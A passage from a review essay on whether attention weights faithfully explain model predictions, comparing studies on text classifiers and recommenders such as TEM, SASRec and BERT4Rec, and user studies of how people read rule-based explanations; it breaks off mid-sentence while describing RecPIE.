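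Much of the disagreement was about what an explanation has to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that people use attention as one possible explanation, and that finding another doesn't refute a plausible one. They also conceded that their results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation. A site that prints "because you seek peace and quiet" makes a claim about what led to the recommendation, so plausibility alone doesn't justify the sentence.

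*On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, a later reply, returns to the fact that some changes to the weights can't affect the output. Once the part of the weights that has no effect is removed, the original and adversarial weights are the same, up to rounding. Replacing the remaining weights with a different set does change the predictions. This is a good answer to the claim that the adversarial weights are rival explanations, but it applies to the reduced weights, while most heat maps show the raw ones.

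### Does the top word support the prediction?

None of these studies checked directly whether the most attended feature counts for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) did so in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test has three steps:

1. Take the feature with the largest explanation weight, ignoring the sign.
2. Remove it and measure the model's confidence in its original prediction.
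3. Count a violation if the confidence moves in the opposite direction to the one the sign implies.

Attention weights are always positive, so they fail whenever removing the top feature makes the model more confident. The test can use any explanation method, and these are the violation rates for attention and three variants of it:

| Explanation weight | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
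|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The weights in the third row are also always positive, but they do better because a different feature has the highest weight. That feature has a large effect, and features with large effects more often support the prediction.

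Liu and colleagues also found that the usual measures of faithfulness hardly distinguished explanations that failed their test from those that passed. An explanation can rank features well by the size of their effects and still present evidence against the prediction as a reason for it. For almost every explanation method they tried, violations generally increased with the number of layers in the model.

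The same weakness appears in a model with only one layer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analysed such a model mathematically in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. The model adds up weighted representations and applies a linear function to the sum, much as TEM does with its leaves. In the paper's opening sentiment example, every method marks "questionable" as important, but attention can't show that the word counts against a positive verdict. When averaged over the model's attention units, or heads, attention also ranks "popular" first, and no other method does. In Lopardo and colleagues' view, neither side of the 2019 dispute had a solid theoretical foundation.

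### When are the weights replaceable?

In *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, Amini and Kosseim (2022) turned the trained alternative into a measure called AtteFa. They train a second model to imitate the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. AtteFa is the difference in predictions divided by the difference in weights, each as a share of its maximum, capped at 1. A value near 0 means that quite different weights gave almost the same predictions.

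On six real datasets, AtteFa was between 0.01 and 0.12 for recurrent networks and between 0.19 and 0.44 for networks that process each word separately. Amini and Kosseim explain the gap using the example sentence "football is life". A recurrent network can store the fact that the text is about sport in its representation of "is", and attention can then shift to that word. When each word is processed separately, only the representation of "football" contains that information.

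A further test used artificial texts made of sentiment words and the filler word "something". For the networks without mixing, AtteFa was 0.82 with one sentiment word per text, about 0.5 with two to ten, and almost 0 when at least three quarters of the words were informative. If many inputs have the same information, the network can put its attention on any of them.

The conclusion that attention is not very faithful on the real datasets even without mixing seems too pessimistic. On balanced data, a second model scores about 0.5 if it has completely different weights and gives every text the same prediction, so a value of 0.44 can mean that changing the weights ruined most of the predictions. The measure also depends on luck in training. When a quarter of the words were informative, four of nine runs without mixing found an almost perfect alternative, while the predictions in the other five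 were nearly useless. The average of 0.27 describes neither outcome. A high value may only mean that training missed an existing alternative.

### Work since 2025

The dispute continues. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) sides with Wiegreffe and Pinter, but still checks its explanations by removing the most attended sentences. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and examines it in models that generate text. Its experiments shift 16 to 24% of the attention and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

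A more productive approach treats attention as raw data for predicting the effect of a removal. This suits large language models, whose hundreds of heads have different functions and so give no single weight per word. High average attention doesn't make a head important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes earlier findings that heads attending strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important, while some with lower attention were essential for handling rare words.

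In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn how much weight to give each attention head. They remove random parts of the input in a set of training examples and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. They then fit one coefficient per head so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts these changes. For a new answer, the method needs only the attention weights the model has already computed. It was about as reliable as methods that repeat the removals for every answer, even for models where averaging the heads was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, with 1,152 heads in its example.

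These results fit both sides of the dispute. Attention contains enough information to predict what matters, but in these models someone has to measure the effects of removals first to learn how to interpret it.

### What carries over to recommenders

The objection about mixed representations does not apply to TEM. A leaf's embedding is the same whichever other leaves are active, and the model applies a linear function to the weighted sum. TEM therefore resembles the models without mixing, in which attention did best.

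The objections about sign and size do apply. For the average version of TEM, the gradient of the score with respect to a leaf's weight is the leaf's output value. Multiplying attention by this gradient, the most reliable variant in the violation test, therefore gives the leaf's contribution to the score. But a contribution can still have the wrong sign for this test, because moving a constant from the intercept to all the leaves changes every contribution without changing any score.

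To avoid this, one can let the gradient pass through softmax, which takes into account that raising one leaf's raw score lowers the other weights. The result is the leaf's weight times the difference between its output value and the weighted average. For item A, where the average is 0.70:

| Leaf | Weight | Contribution | Weight × difference from average | Change in score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
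| 1 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.72 | +1.80 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.37 |

Removing a leaf changes the score by the negative of the fourth column divided by one minus the leaf's weight. An explanation based on the fourth column therefore always passes the violation test if softmax redistributes the removed leaf's attention. The explanation by highest attention fails the test for item A because removing leaf 1 raises the score.

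Replaceable weights are probably a problem for TEM too, even without mixing. Its 500 active rules all come from the same nine kinds of side information, so many of them must overlap. This is closer to a text full of sentiment words than to one with a single telling word. Retraining TEM from other random starting values might miss an alternative with different top rules. A more direct search would train a second TEM to give the same scores with different weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for text. Giving all leaves equal weight would be an even simpler comparison, and TEM's tiny lead over GBDT+LR in ranking suggests that this might not worsen its rankings much.

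All of these objections apply to Transformer recommenders, which typically predict a user's next choice from the earlier ones. Each layer mixes the list of numbers for each past choice with those for the others, so a large weight in the last layer on the third film someone watched may largely reflect the fifth. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) measures the interactions within each layer from the whole attention block, including the residual connection, which carries each input past the attention step unchanged and which the attention weights leave out.

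The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues could probably be adapted to these recommenders by hiding random sets of past choices and fitting a coefficient for each head. Since a coefficient can be negative, the result could mark a past choice as lowering the score. But each head would have the same coefficient for all users and items, so its attention would always count as raising the score or always as lowering it, whether the user loved the film or abandoned it after ten minutes.

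## Do attention explanations match what recommenders do when tested?

In the broadest test of this question so far, from September 2026, Pandey and colleagues compared ten methods of scoring how much each of a user's past choices mattered to a prediction. Two of the methods use attention weights. The researchers tested the methods by hiding past choices from a model.

Hiding inputs has a well-known pitfall. A recommender trained on complete histories has never seen a gap, so its prediction may change because the input looks strange and not because useful information is gone. One remedy is to retrain the model after every removal, which is slow. Pandey and colleagues instead trained two models of the same design. The first learned from complete histories and supplied the importance scores. For the second, they blanked out each past choice with a probability of 5% during training, so that it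 would get used to gaps. The test then has four steps:

1. Sort a user's past choices by their importance to the first model.
2. Divide them into about 20 groups, each with 5% of the choices.
3. Hide one group at a time from the second model, and average the predicted probability over all test histories.
4. Compute the correlation between the average importance of the groups and these probabilities.

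Faithful scores should give a correlation close to −1, because hiding a more important group should lower the probability more. A positive correlation means the probability stays higher when the "important" choices are hidden than when the unimportant ones are.

Attention tracing, the first of the two attention methods, follows the weights from the last position back through all layers and heads to the past choices. The second, Grad-SAM, also uses the weights but multiplies them by their gradients, much like the variant that did best in the violation test of Liu and colleagues. Pandey and colleagues applied both methods to a plain Transformer and to two widely used recommenders, SASRec and BERT4Rec. SASRec lets each past choice attend only to itself and earlier ones, while BERT4Rec also lets it attend to later ones. The models predicted whether someone would watch a video for at least 18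 seconds on KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos, and predicted the next film on MovieLens.

| Model | Method | KuaiRand, 100 past videos | KuaiRand, 1,000 past videos | MovieLens, 200 past films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | Attention tracing | +0.93 | +0.18 | −0.95 |
| Plain Transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.83 | −0.31 | −0.99 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.38 | +0.14 | −0.03 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.90 |
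| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.94 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.88 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| Random importance scores | | −0.07 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

For the plain Transformer, attention tracing was nearly perfect on films but almost entirely wrong on short videos. On films, it worked for two of the models but was no better than random for SASRec. A good result for one model on one dataset therefore doesn't justify trusting attention for another model or dataset.

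The +0.93 may be an extreme case of the sign problem. If the model attended mainly to videos that counted against the prediction, hiding them would raise the probability. Using the gradient, which includes the direction of the effect, changed +0.93 to −0.83, which fits this reading. But Pandey and colleagues did not check the direction separately, and the gradient may simply have moved other videos to the top.

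Grad-SAM did worse on long histories, but only in the plain Transformer, and not steadily:

| Past videos | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | −0.75 | −0.83 | −0.81 | −0.95 | −0.37 | −0.67 | −0.31 |

Pandey and colleagues blame softmax, which divides the attention among more and more videos, so the weights become nearly equal. With 1,000 videos, the average weight is 0.001. This can't be the whole explanation, because SASRec and BERT4Rec also use softmax and their correlations were slightly better with 1,000 videos than with 100.

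### What the correlations leave out

Each correlation in the benchmark comes from about 20 averages, so it doesn't show whether "because you watched this" correctly explains one particular recommendation. Suppose that hiding the top group lowers the probability by 0.10 for 60% of users and raises it by 0.05 for the rest. The average falls by 0.04, but the explanation misleads 40% of users. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effects. It can be −1 even if hiding the top group lowers the probability only from 0.700 to 0.699.

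The importance scores describe the first model, but the test measures the second, so a faithful explanation of the first can get a bad result if the two rely on different choices. A good result may partly mean that some films are informative for any model.

The second model was also trained with choices removed at random, whereas the test removes, for example, the five most important ones together, so training did not prepare it for every kind of removal. If two similar films are in different groups, hiding one always leaves the other visible, so both may look unimportant.

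The benchmark can't show whether gradients alone are better than attention. Integrated Gradients and most other gradient methods had correlations between −0.79 and −0.99, but Pandey and colleagues ran them on a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring choices and has no attention. On the KuaiRand histories of 100 videos, Integrated Gradients spread the importance evenly over time, while Grad-SAM on BERT4Rec concentrated it on recent videos, and both did well in the test. The two networks may use the history differently, or the methods may differ. Finding out would require running both methods on the same network. Gradient methods can also do badly. Grad-CAM was no better than random on films and had a correlation of +0.46 on the long video histories.

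The KuaiRand results come from only 100 of the dataset's 1,000 users, to reduce the resources needed. The paper's tables include KuaiRand results for SASRec and BERT4Rec, which contradicts the appendix that describes both models as trained only on MovieLens.

### A test in which attention did well

An earlier study of SASRec and BERT4Rec was more favourable to attention. For *Is attention explanation?*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Baumhauer (2021) trained both models on film, beauty-product and two video-game datasets. Baumhauer then deleted past choices one at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and measured how much the predicted probabilities of all possible next items shifted. The probabilities shifted about as fast when choices were ranked by attention as when they were ranked by gradient, and faster than when choices were deleted at random.

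Tracing attention through the layers also gave nearly the same order as gradients, with an average rank correlation between 0.71 and 0.99 depending on the model and dataset. With Shapley values, the correlation was only between 0.07 and 0.58. Some of that gap is probably noise, since Baumhauer estimated the Shapley values from 1,024 random subsets of each history, and a history of 50 films has about 10¹⁵ subsets.

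Both studies tested SASRec on MovieLens films, yet attention beat random deletion in only one of them. This may be because Baumhauer counted any shift in the predictions, while Pandey and colleagues looked for a fall in the probability of one particular outcome. Attention would do well on the first measure and badly on the second if it picks out influential films without distinguishing those that raise a score from those that lower it. Baumhauer's gradients and Shapley values were also unsigned. But the studies differ in other ways too, since Baumhauer used 50 past films where Pandey and colleagues used 200, and deleted films without using a second model trained on histories with gaps.

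Baumhauer also noticed that BERT4Rec's predictions changed a lot after a few deletions, while SASRec's changed gradually, and concluded that BERT4Rec probably relies on a few very important choices and SASRec on many. This might be why attention tracing did better for BERT4Rec in the benchmark. If 50 films each matter a little, they are hard to rank, and even a correct ranking is a poor explanation because the top film accounts for little of the score.

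Attention weights can also correctly explain a bad recommendation. Zhou (2023), in *Attention Calibration for Transformer-based Sequential Recommendation*, found that large weights often fall on less relevant items and that this can make recommendations inaccurate. The suspected causes are noisy histories and how the models represent item order. An explanation that names an accidental click as the reason for a poor recommendation could therefore be correct.

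### Removing films and retraining

Hiding a film from a trained model doesn't remove what the model learned from it. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) searched for the smallest set of films such that the top recommendation would be different if the user had never watched them. For one recommendation of *The Godfather II*, the set was *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*. Without these two, the model would have recommended *Apt Pupil*.

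The experiment used data from 452 MovieLens users, who had rated an average of 135 films each, and a recommender called RCF, which attends to a user's past films and to relations between films. The simplest method removes films from the user's history in order of attention weight until the top recommendation changes. An improved version uses the same order but skips any film whose removal would not reduce the top recommendation's lead over the second-ranked film.

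The rival methods order the films by estimated influence, meaning how much a score would change if one retrained the model without that film in the user's history. The estimate comes from the gradients and the curvature of the training loss, which saves retraining the model for every film. Tran and colleagues' own method, ACCENT, estimates the influence on the lead over a particular replacement:

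influence on the lead = influence on the recommended film's score − influence on the replacement's score

Suppose a recommender scores *The Godfather II* 0.30 above *Apt Pupil*. Removing one film from the user's history would lower both scores by 0.50, leaving the gap unchanged. Removing another would lower only the score of *The Godfather II*, by 0.20. A method based only on this score starts with the first film, while ACCENT starts with the second because removing it narrows the gap. ACCENT then adds films to the removal set until their combined influence on the gap exceeds 0.30. It repeats this for each of the k highest-ranked films as a possible replacement and keeps the smallest set.

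Tran and colleagues then removed each set from the training data, retrained the model and checked whether the expected replacement really came first. With k = 5, the results were:

| Order of removal | Expected replacement came first | Average number of films removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 73% | 9.4 |
| Attention, skipping films that don't reduce the lead | 77% | 3.6 |
| Influence on the score | 81% | 4.9 |
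| Influence on the score, skipping films that don't reduce the lead | 82% | 4.2 |
| ACCENT | 82% | 2.8 |

Choosing films by attention worked less well, but removing about nine of the 135 still changed the recommendation as expected in almost three quarters of cases. With the skipping rule, it required fewer removals than choosing films by their influence on the score, but it was right less often. The results hardly changed when the replacement could come from the top 10 or 20.

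The skipping rule seems to have helped more than the choice between attention and influence. For attention, it cut the average number of films from 9.4 to 3.6. Tran and colleagues did not test a random order with the same rule, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the weights.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to attention. Retraining can change every number in the model. Influence estimates are designed to predict those changes, while the attention methods hold the model fixed. Tran and colleagues also altered RCF to make the influence estimates work, replacing its activation function, switching off the random dropout used in training, and giving it one training example per interaction instead of fifty. Influence estimates can also be wrong. On a second recommender, which has no attention, ACCENT was right in only 57% of cases.

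Attention also did not do well in a removal test without retraining. In *CLEAR*, Nisimov, Rohekar and colleagues (2022) removed films from MovieLens sessions given to a trained BERT4Rec until its recommendation changed. One method chose which films to remove directly from the attention weights. The other used the attention matrix to work out which films are still related to the recommendation after accounting for the other films. For example, a sequel may get a lot of attention only because it resembles the first film, so removing it may be unnecessary.

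The second method found smaller sets in about half of the sessions and larger ones in 8%. It also needed a third as many runs of the model. Both methods worked from attention, so the weights contained useful information about the recommendation, but the simpler method made worse use of it.

### Shuffling the weights

An easier test keeps the features fixed and shuffles the attention weights among them, as Jain and Wallace did for text. But even if the prediction changes, that does not show that the feature with the highest weight was the reason for the original prediction.

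Item A from the earlier sections is a counterexample. Its three leaves have output values of −0.5, 2.0 and 4.0, and these are all the ways to distribute the weights:

| Weight of leaf 1 | Weight of leaf 2 | Weight of leaf 3 | Cross-feature term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 (original) |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.35 |
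| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.95 |

Every shuffle changes the score, by 1.36 on average, so the weights affect it. Yet leaf 1, which has the highest weight, lowers the score. In the second row, the score differs from the original even though leaf 1 keeps its weight of 0.6, so a change can come entirely from the other leaves. Shuffling therefore tests the weights as a group, not the one or two that an explanation cites.

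*When Attention Turn To Be Explanation* (Matamoros Aragon, Zoppis and Manzoni, 2023) is the smallest of the shuffling studies on recommenders, with 20 MovieLens users and 250 films. Shuffling changed the predicted ratings, but the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no numbers. The model is also unusual because its training penalizes attention weights that differ from the user's observed ratings, which makes the weights a second prediction of those ratings. The result may therefore not apply to models trained without this penalty.

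Jain and Madhyastha (2019), in *Model Explanations under Calibration*, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each prediction of DeepICF, a recommender that attends to a user's past films. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. DeepICF was overconfident, and the more confident it was, the less shuffling changed its output. They concluded that attention explanations become less reliable when the model is overconfident.

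Shuffling may seem to have no effect on confident predictions largely because of how scores are converted into probabilities. Adding 1 to a score of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but adding 1 to a score of 5 raises it only from 0.993 to 0.998. Shuffling could therefore change the scores of confident predictions as much as those of uncertain ones while barely changing their probabilities. The same objection applies to the researchers' remedy, which was to give the rarer positive examples more weight in training. The new model reacted more strongly to shuffling, and they took this to mean that its explanations were more reliable, but it may only have produced less extreme probabilities. Measuring the change in the score before its conversion into a probability would avoid the problem.

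Jain and Madhyastha's other experiment is more informative. They trained DeepICF ten times with different random seeds. Its hit rate barely varied (70.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points), but the past films that received the most attention changed from one version to another. For each prediction, they took the 10% of past films with the most attention in each version and divided the number of films that two versions shared by the number that appeared in either. For confident positive predictions, this ratio averaged about 0.5, which means that two lists of ten films would share six or seven.

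Each version's explanation could still be faithful to that version, since the ten models may have relied on different films. Even so, the reason a user sees for the same recommendation would depend partly on a random number. This comparison is missing for TEM.

### Attention as credit for advertising

*LiDDA* (Bencina, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how LinkedIn uses attention weights to credit emails and advertisements for sales and sign-ups. A model predicts from a person's sequence of contacts with LinkedIn's marketing whether that person will sign up or buy something, and each contact's share of the attention is treated as its share of the credit. The model has a single attention layer and no recurrent network, because mixing information between contacts would have made the weights harder to interpret.

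Bencina and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one whose attention weights they shuffled within each sequence. They trained each version 30 times and measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. Shuffling lowered the median AUC from 0.956 to 0.928, and they concluded that the weights have some explanatory power. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the shuffled model kept 94% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. They note that the task is easy because the composition of buyers' sequences differs noticeably from that of non-buyers' sequences.

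LinkedIn also ran real experiments, which few recommender studies can do. In three tests, it withheld certain emails from a random group of members and estimated what share of sign-ups and sales the emails had caused. The paper also reports how far the model's own predictions fall when one deletes the emails from its input:

| Test | Share caused by the emails, with 95% interval | Credit according to attention | Fall in the model's prediction |
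|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7% (1.5 to 20.0) | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 14.1% (3.4 to 24.8) | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 12.5% (2.1 to 27.7) | 15.2% | 9.5% |

Bencina and colleagues emphasize that attention agrees with the experiments. In all three tests, it comes closer to the experimental results than the model's predictions do, but the intervals are wide enough to include both. As a measure of what the model depends on, attention was off by about five percentage points in each test. It attributed the most to the emails in test 3, which the model's prediction depended on least.

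This may not matter to an advertiser who wants to know what the emails achieved, but if a recommender uses attention to explain its own score, the weights have to match the last column. The agreement with the experiments may also be partly due to a correction described in the paper, which adjusts the weights during training towards the credit that a separate statistical model gives to each marketing channel.

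### Planted rules

With real data, nobody knows for certain which combinations of features matter, so *Interpretable Click-Through Rate Prediction through Hierarchical Attention* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) tests its model, InterHAt, on artificial data with a known rule. InterHAt first mixes the features in a Transformer, then builds combinations of two, three or more features in stages, with separate attention weights at each stage.

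The researchers generated 100,000 records with ten fields, each with ten possible values. In one version, the probability of a click was 0.9 if fields 3 and 4 both had certain values, and 0.2 otherwise. A second version used a one-field rule, and a third used a three-field rule. They then averaged the attention weights over the records that satisfied the rule. With the two-field rule, fields 3 and 4 stood out clearly at the second stage. With the three-field rule, some of the fields stood out at the first two stages and all of them at the third. At the fourth stage, with no fields left to identify, the weights were nearly equal.

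This is good evidence that attention can find a strong pattern, but the conditions were easy. The fields were independent, whereas in real data fields such as age and travel style might be proxies for each other. The heat maps also average over many records and leave out those that did not satisfy the rule, even though a site would have to explain recommendations for those records too.

Most importantly, all three planted rules raise the probability of a click, so the test could not reveal a sign error. Li and colleagues do describe opposing effects in their introduction, where being young makes someone more likely to click on a horror film but less likely to do so at eight in the morning. They also never removed the highlighted fields to see whether the prediction changed, so the test compares attention with the pattern in the data, not with what the model does.

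Checks against people's tastes have the same limitation. To test whether attention identifies preferences, *Recommendation with Attribute-aware Product Networks* (2019) compares the 40 users who had the largest weights for actors with the 40 who had the smallest and 40 random users.

### The missing test of cross features

No study seems to have removed the most attended cross features from TEM, or from a similar model, and measured the effect. *Explainable Recommender Systems via Resolving Learning Representations* (2020) provides a pattern for such a test with a different recommender. For 200 users, it removes the past items or attributes with the highest importance scores and measures how far the prediction shifts. It compares this with removing the same number of past items at random, and with removing the items named by a separate explanation method. A version for TEM could work like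 this:

1. Train TEM several times with different random seeds, and take the top-ranked attraction for each of a few thousand users, since those are the recommendations a site would explain.
2. Rank the 500 active rules by attention weight, by contribution, by weight times difference from the average, and at random.
3. Remove the first 1, 3, 10 and 50 rules of each ranking, let softmax redistribute the attention, and recompute the score.
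4. Record whether the score rises or falls, by how much, and how often another attraction takes first place.

The last of these measures would require removing a rule from every attraction it applies to. The rule about women who seek peace and quiet holds for all places tagged "Walk Around", so it may support the Shard's competitors as much as the Shard.

In the average version of TEM, the weights and output values are enough to calculate how removing a single rule changes the score, as with item A. We don't know how often the most attended rule in a trained model is like leaf 1, whose removal raises the score. Anyone with the trained model could count these cases in an afternoon.

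Removing many rules is harder to interpret because TEM was always given exactly 500 rules per pair. One should also repeat the test on a second copy trained with some rules hidden at random, as Pandey and colleagues did with past choices. Overlap between rules is the bigger problem. If 40 rules mention the same tag, removing three of them may barely change the score even though the tag matters a lot. The test should therefore change the attribute itself as well.

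Attention may also be spread almost evenly across the rules. With weights of 0.002, removing three rules whose output values are each 1 above the average would lower the score by only 0.006. No short explanation could then account for much of the score, even if attention ranked the rules correctly.

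## Can people understand these explanations and use them to correct recommendations?

Even if a site found three rules that account for most of a score, they would help only travellers who can understand them. Researchers have tested how people interpret similar rules, though apparently not TEM's own.

### Reading rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and showed them invented rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about either subject. For each question, participants read a set of rules, some facts about one alien and a recommendation, then decided whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

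Most of the same team repeated the experiment with 900 people and two further tasks. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, also asked participants to work out a recommendation themselves, and to decide whether changing one fact would change the answer. These are the estimated effects on the time people took, in seconds:

| Change to the rules | 2018, food | 2018, medicine | 2019, food | 2019, medicine |
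|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term on the output side of each rule | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more concept to work out | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Spelling the concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

The rule sets compared in the fourth row either defined a term, such as "windy" for an alien who was coughing or checking the news, and used it in later lines, or wrote out the conditions each time. The researchers had expected the defined terms to save time, but people were faster without them. A site that shortened TEM's conditions to a label such as "quiet sightseer" might therefore make its explanations slower to check. Some of TEM's conditions, such as "Urban Explorer", are already labels of this sort, and the published rules don't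 define them.

Changes to the rules had much less effect on accuracy, and none made a statistically significant difference in the 2019 experiments. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules mostly slowed them down. Someone choosing an attraction on a travel site has no such instruction and may skip or misread a long rule. The results also describe people who could already do the task. Only 367 of the 900 participants in 2019 remained in the analysis, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The researchers suspect that many of those who failed were rushing to get paid.

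The type of question mattered more for accuracy. In the experiment on length, people's odds of answering correctly were four to five times lower when they had to judge the effect of a changed fact than when they had to work out a recommendation. Someone who gets 95% of the easier questions right would get about 80% of the harder ones. A user asks the harder kind when she wants to know whether the Shard would still come first if she were ten years younger.

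Neither experiment measured the effect of lengthening a single rule from two conditions to six, the maximum in TEM. The researchers lengthened the output side instead, because readers could scan the input conditions quickly. TEM's five published rules have three to five conditions each, and readers can probably check them against their own age and country easily enough, even with a negation or two.

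Understanding the recommendation is much harder. The alien rules were complete, so participants could derive the right answer from the lines on the screen. A TEM user sees only three rules out of 500, so she can confirm that a rule applies to her but can't work out the score. Showing all 500 would not help, because reading them at one to four seconds per line would take between eight minutes and half an hour, if the estimates held for such a long list, and she would still have to do the arithmetic.

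Narayanan and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how accurate and how complete a recommender's explanations were. Completeness was important for forming a correct idea of how the system worked.

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), a newer experiment, tested ways to simplify explanations made of logical statements. It assigned 97 people to the original explanations or to versions that grouped details, removed them, or did both. The versions differed in how fast people answered and in how accurately, though the accuracy difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). People's ratings of how useful the explanations were did not differ. The smallest group had only 15 people, so the accuracy result could easily fail to replicate, but it is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people for their opinion.

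### Useful, convincing or understood

Most user studies of recommender explanations ask for opinions, though about different things. In the evaluation of NARRE, the recommender that highlights whole reviews, people judged how useful the selected reviews were, which is a reasonable question for a shop to ask. But a review that mentions a broken zip helps a shopper whether or not it influenced the score, so these judgments can't show that it did. Tao and colleagues object that nothing in such models guarantees that the explanations are faithful.

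Tao and colleagues collected 300 questionnaires for their own recommender, FacT, which derives the embeddings themselves from rules. Each participant read the reviews written by a randomly chosen Amazon or Yelp user, inferred that user's tastes and answered on their behalf, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive). EFM and MTER are older recommenders that also take their explanations from product features mentioned in reviews.

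| Question | Data | EFM | MTER | FacT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with the recommendations? | Amazon | 3.64 | 3.96 | 4.45 |
| | Yelp | 3.45 | 4.06 | 4.30 |
| Do the explanations match your preference? | Amazon | 3.48 | 3.88 | 4.03 |
| | Yelp | 3.40 | 3.87 | 4.13 |
| Do you have any idea how we make recommendations? | Amazon | 3.07 | 3.02 | 3.88 |
| | Yelp | 2.98 | 3.26 | 3.94 |

FacT's lead on the last question is encouraging for the use of rules as explanations. But the question measures whether people felt they understood the system, and the study didn't test whether they did. Participants also liked FacT's recommendations better, which may have led them to rate everything else higher. FacT's lead on whether the explanations matched the person's preferences was not statistically significant.

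A second test was more realistic because participants answered for themselves. Each person tried both FacT, which asked how they liked certain features, and a rival system, FMF, which asked how they liked certain items. On Yelp, 70 people found FacT's explanations more helpful for understanding the recommendations, and 34 preferred FMF's. On Amazon, the split was 64 to 43. These users had just told the system what they liked, so they could easily recognize an explanation that repeated their answers. TEM's users would not have that help in understanding a rule based on their not being aged 50 to 64.

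People can also feel that they understand a recommendation when the explanation has nothing to do with how the model works. This follows from an experiment in *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?* (Zanon, Rocha and Manzato, 2023). Fifty-five people, nearly all Brazilian, each chose ten films they liked and then got five recommendations with two sets of explanations, all of the form "like these films you chose, this one is a drama". Two algorithms picked the shared attributes from a database of facts about films, without using any information from inside the recommender. ExpLOD v2 prefers common attributes such as "drama", while PEM prefers rarer and more varied ones.

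More people said that ExpLOD v2 helped them understand why the system had suggested the films and made them trust the system. PEM was better at persuading people and telling them something new. Zanon and colleagues conclude that familiar attributes promote trust and a sense of transparency, while varied ones promote persuasion and engagement. The sample is small, and an earlier study had found PEM better on trust as well. Neither set of explanations revealed the recommender's actual reasons, so the difference in how well people felt they understood the suggestions can't reflect a difference in faithfulness. A site could probably make TEM seem more transparent just by showing rules with familiar tags.

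Zanon and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether researchers can predict such judgments without asking users, so they computed how common the attributes in the explanations were and how much they varied. PEM's explanations were much more varied, with an average of 4.8 different attributes in five explanations, compared with 3.1 for ExpLOD v2. Users' answers leaned in the same direction, but only 25 of the 55 called PEM's explanations more diverse. Such measures may be good enough to discard a bad design early, but not to replace a user study. Yet only 14 of the 103 papers on recommender explanations that Zanon and colleagues reviewed included an experiment with users, and about 60% relied on hand-picked examples or on measures of word overlap with real reviews.

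A stricter test measures what readers can infer about the model. In *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information* (2024), people read generated explanations for different items, and the researchers compared the preferences they formed with the difference between the model's predicted ratings. A method that rewards agreement between explanation and rating did best. This is closer to testing whether people understand the model, but a text that only praised the higher-rated item would also pass.

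*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) describes a study design that measures these outcomes separately. Participants see an explanation, which then disappears. They decide whether they would accept the recommendation, answer two factual questions about the explanation's content, and finally rate how well they understood it. The decision comes first so that the factual questions don't draw attention to particular details before participants make it. A version for TEM would also need questions about the model, such as whether the Shard would still rank first for an American with the same past visits. Researchers can get the correct answer by running the trained model.

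### When a useful explanation need not be faithful

"Useful" has another meaning in a recent system called RecPIE. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, call an explanation useful if it makes the recommender's predictions more accurate. A language model writes one reason why a person might like a place and one why she might not. A recommender takes both texts as input, along with embeddings of the person, the place and past visits, and predicts a rating. The language model's training then depends on a reward:

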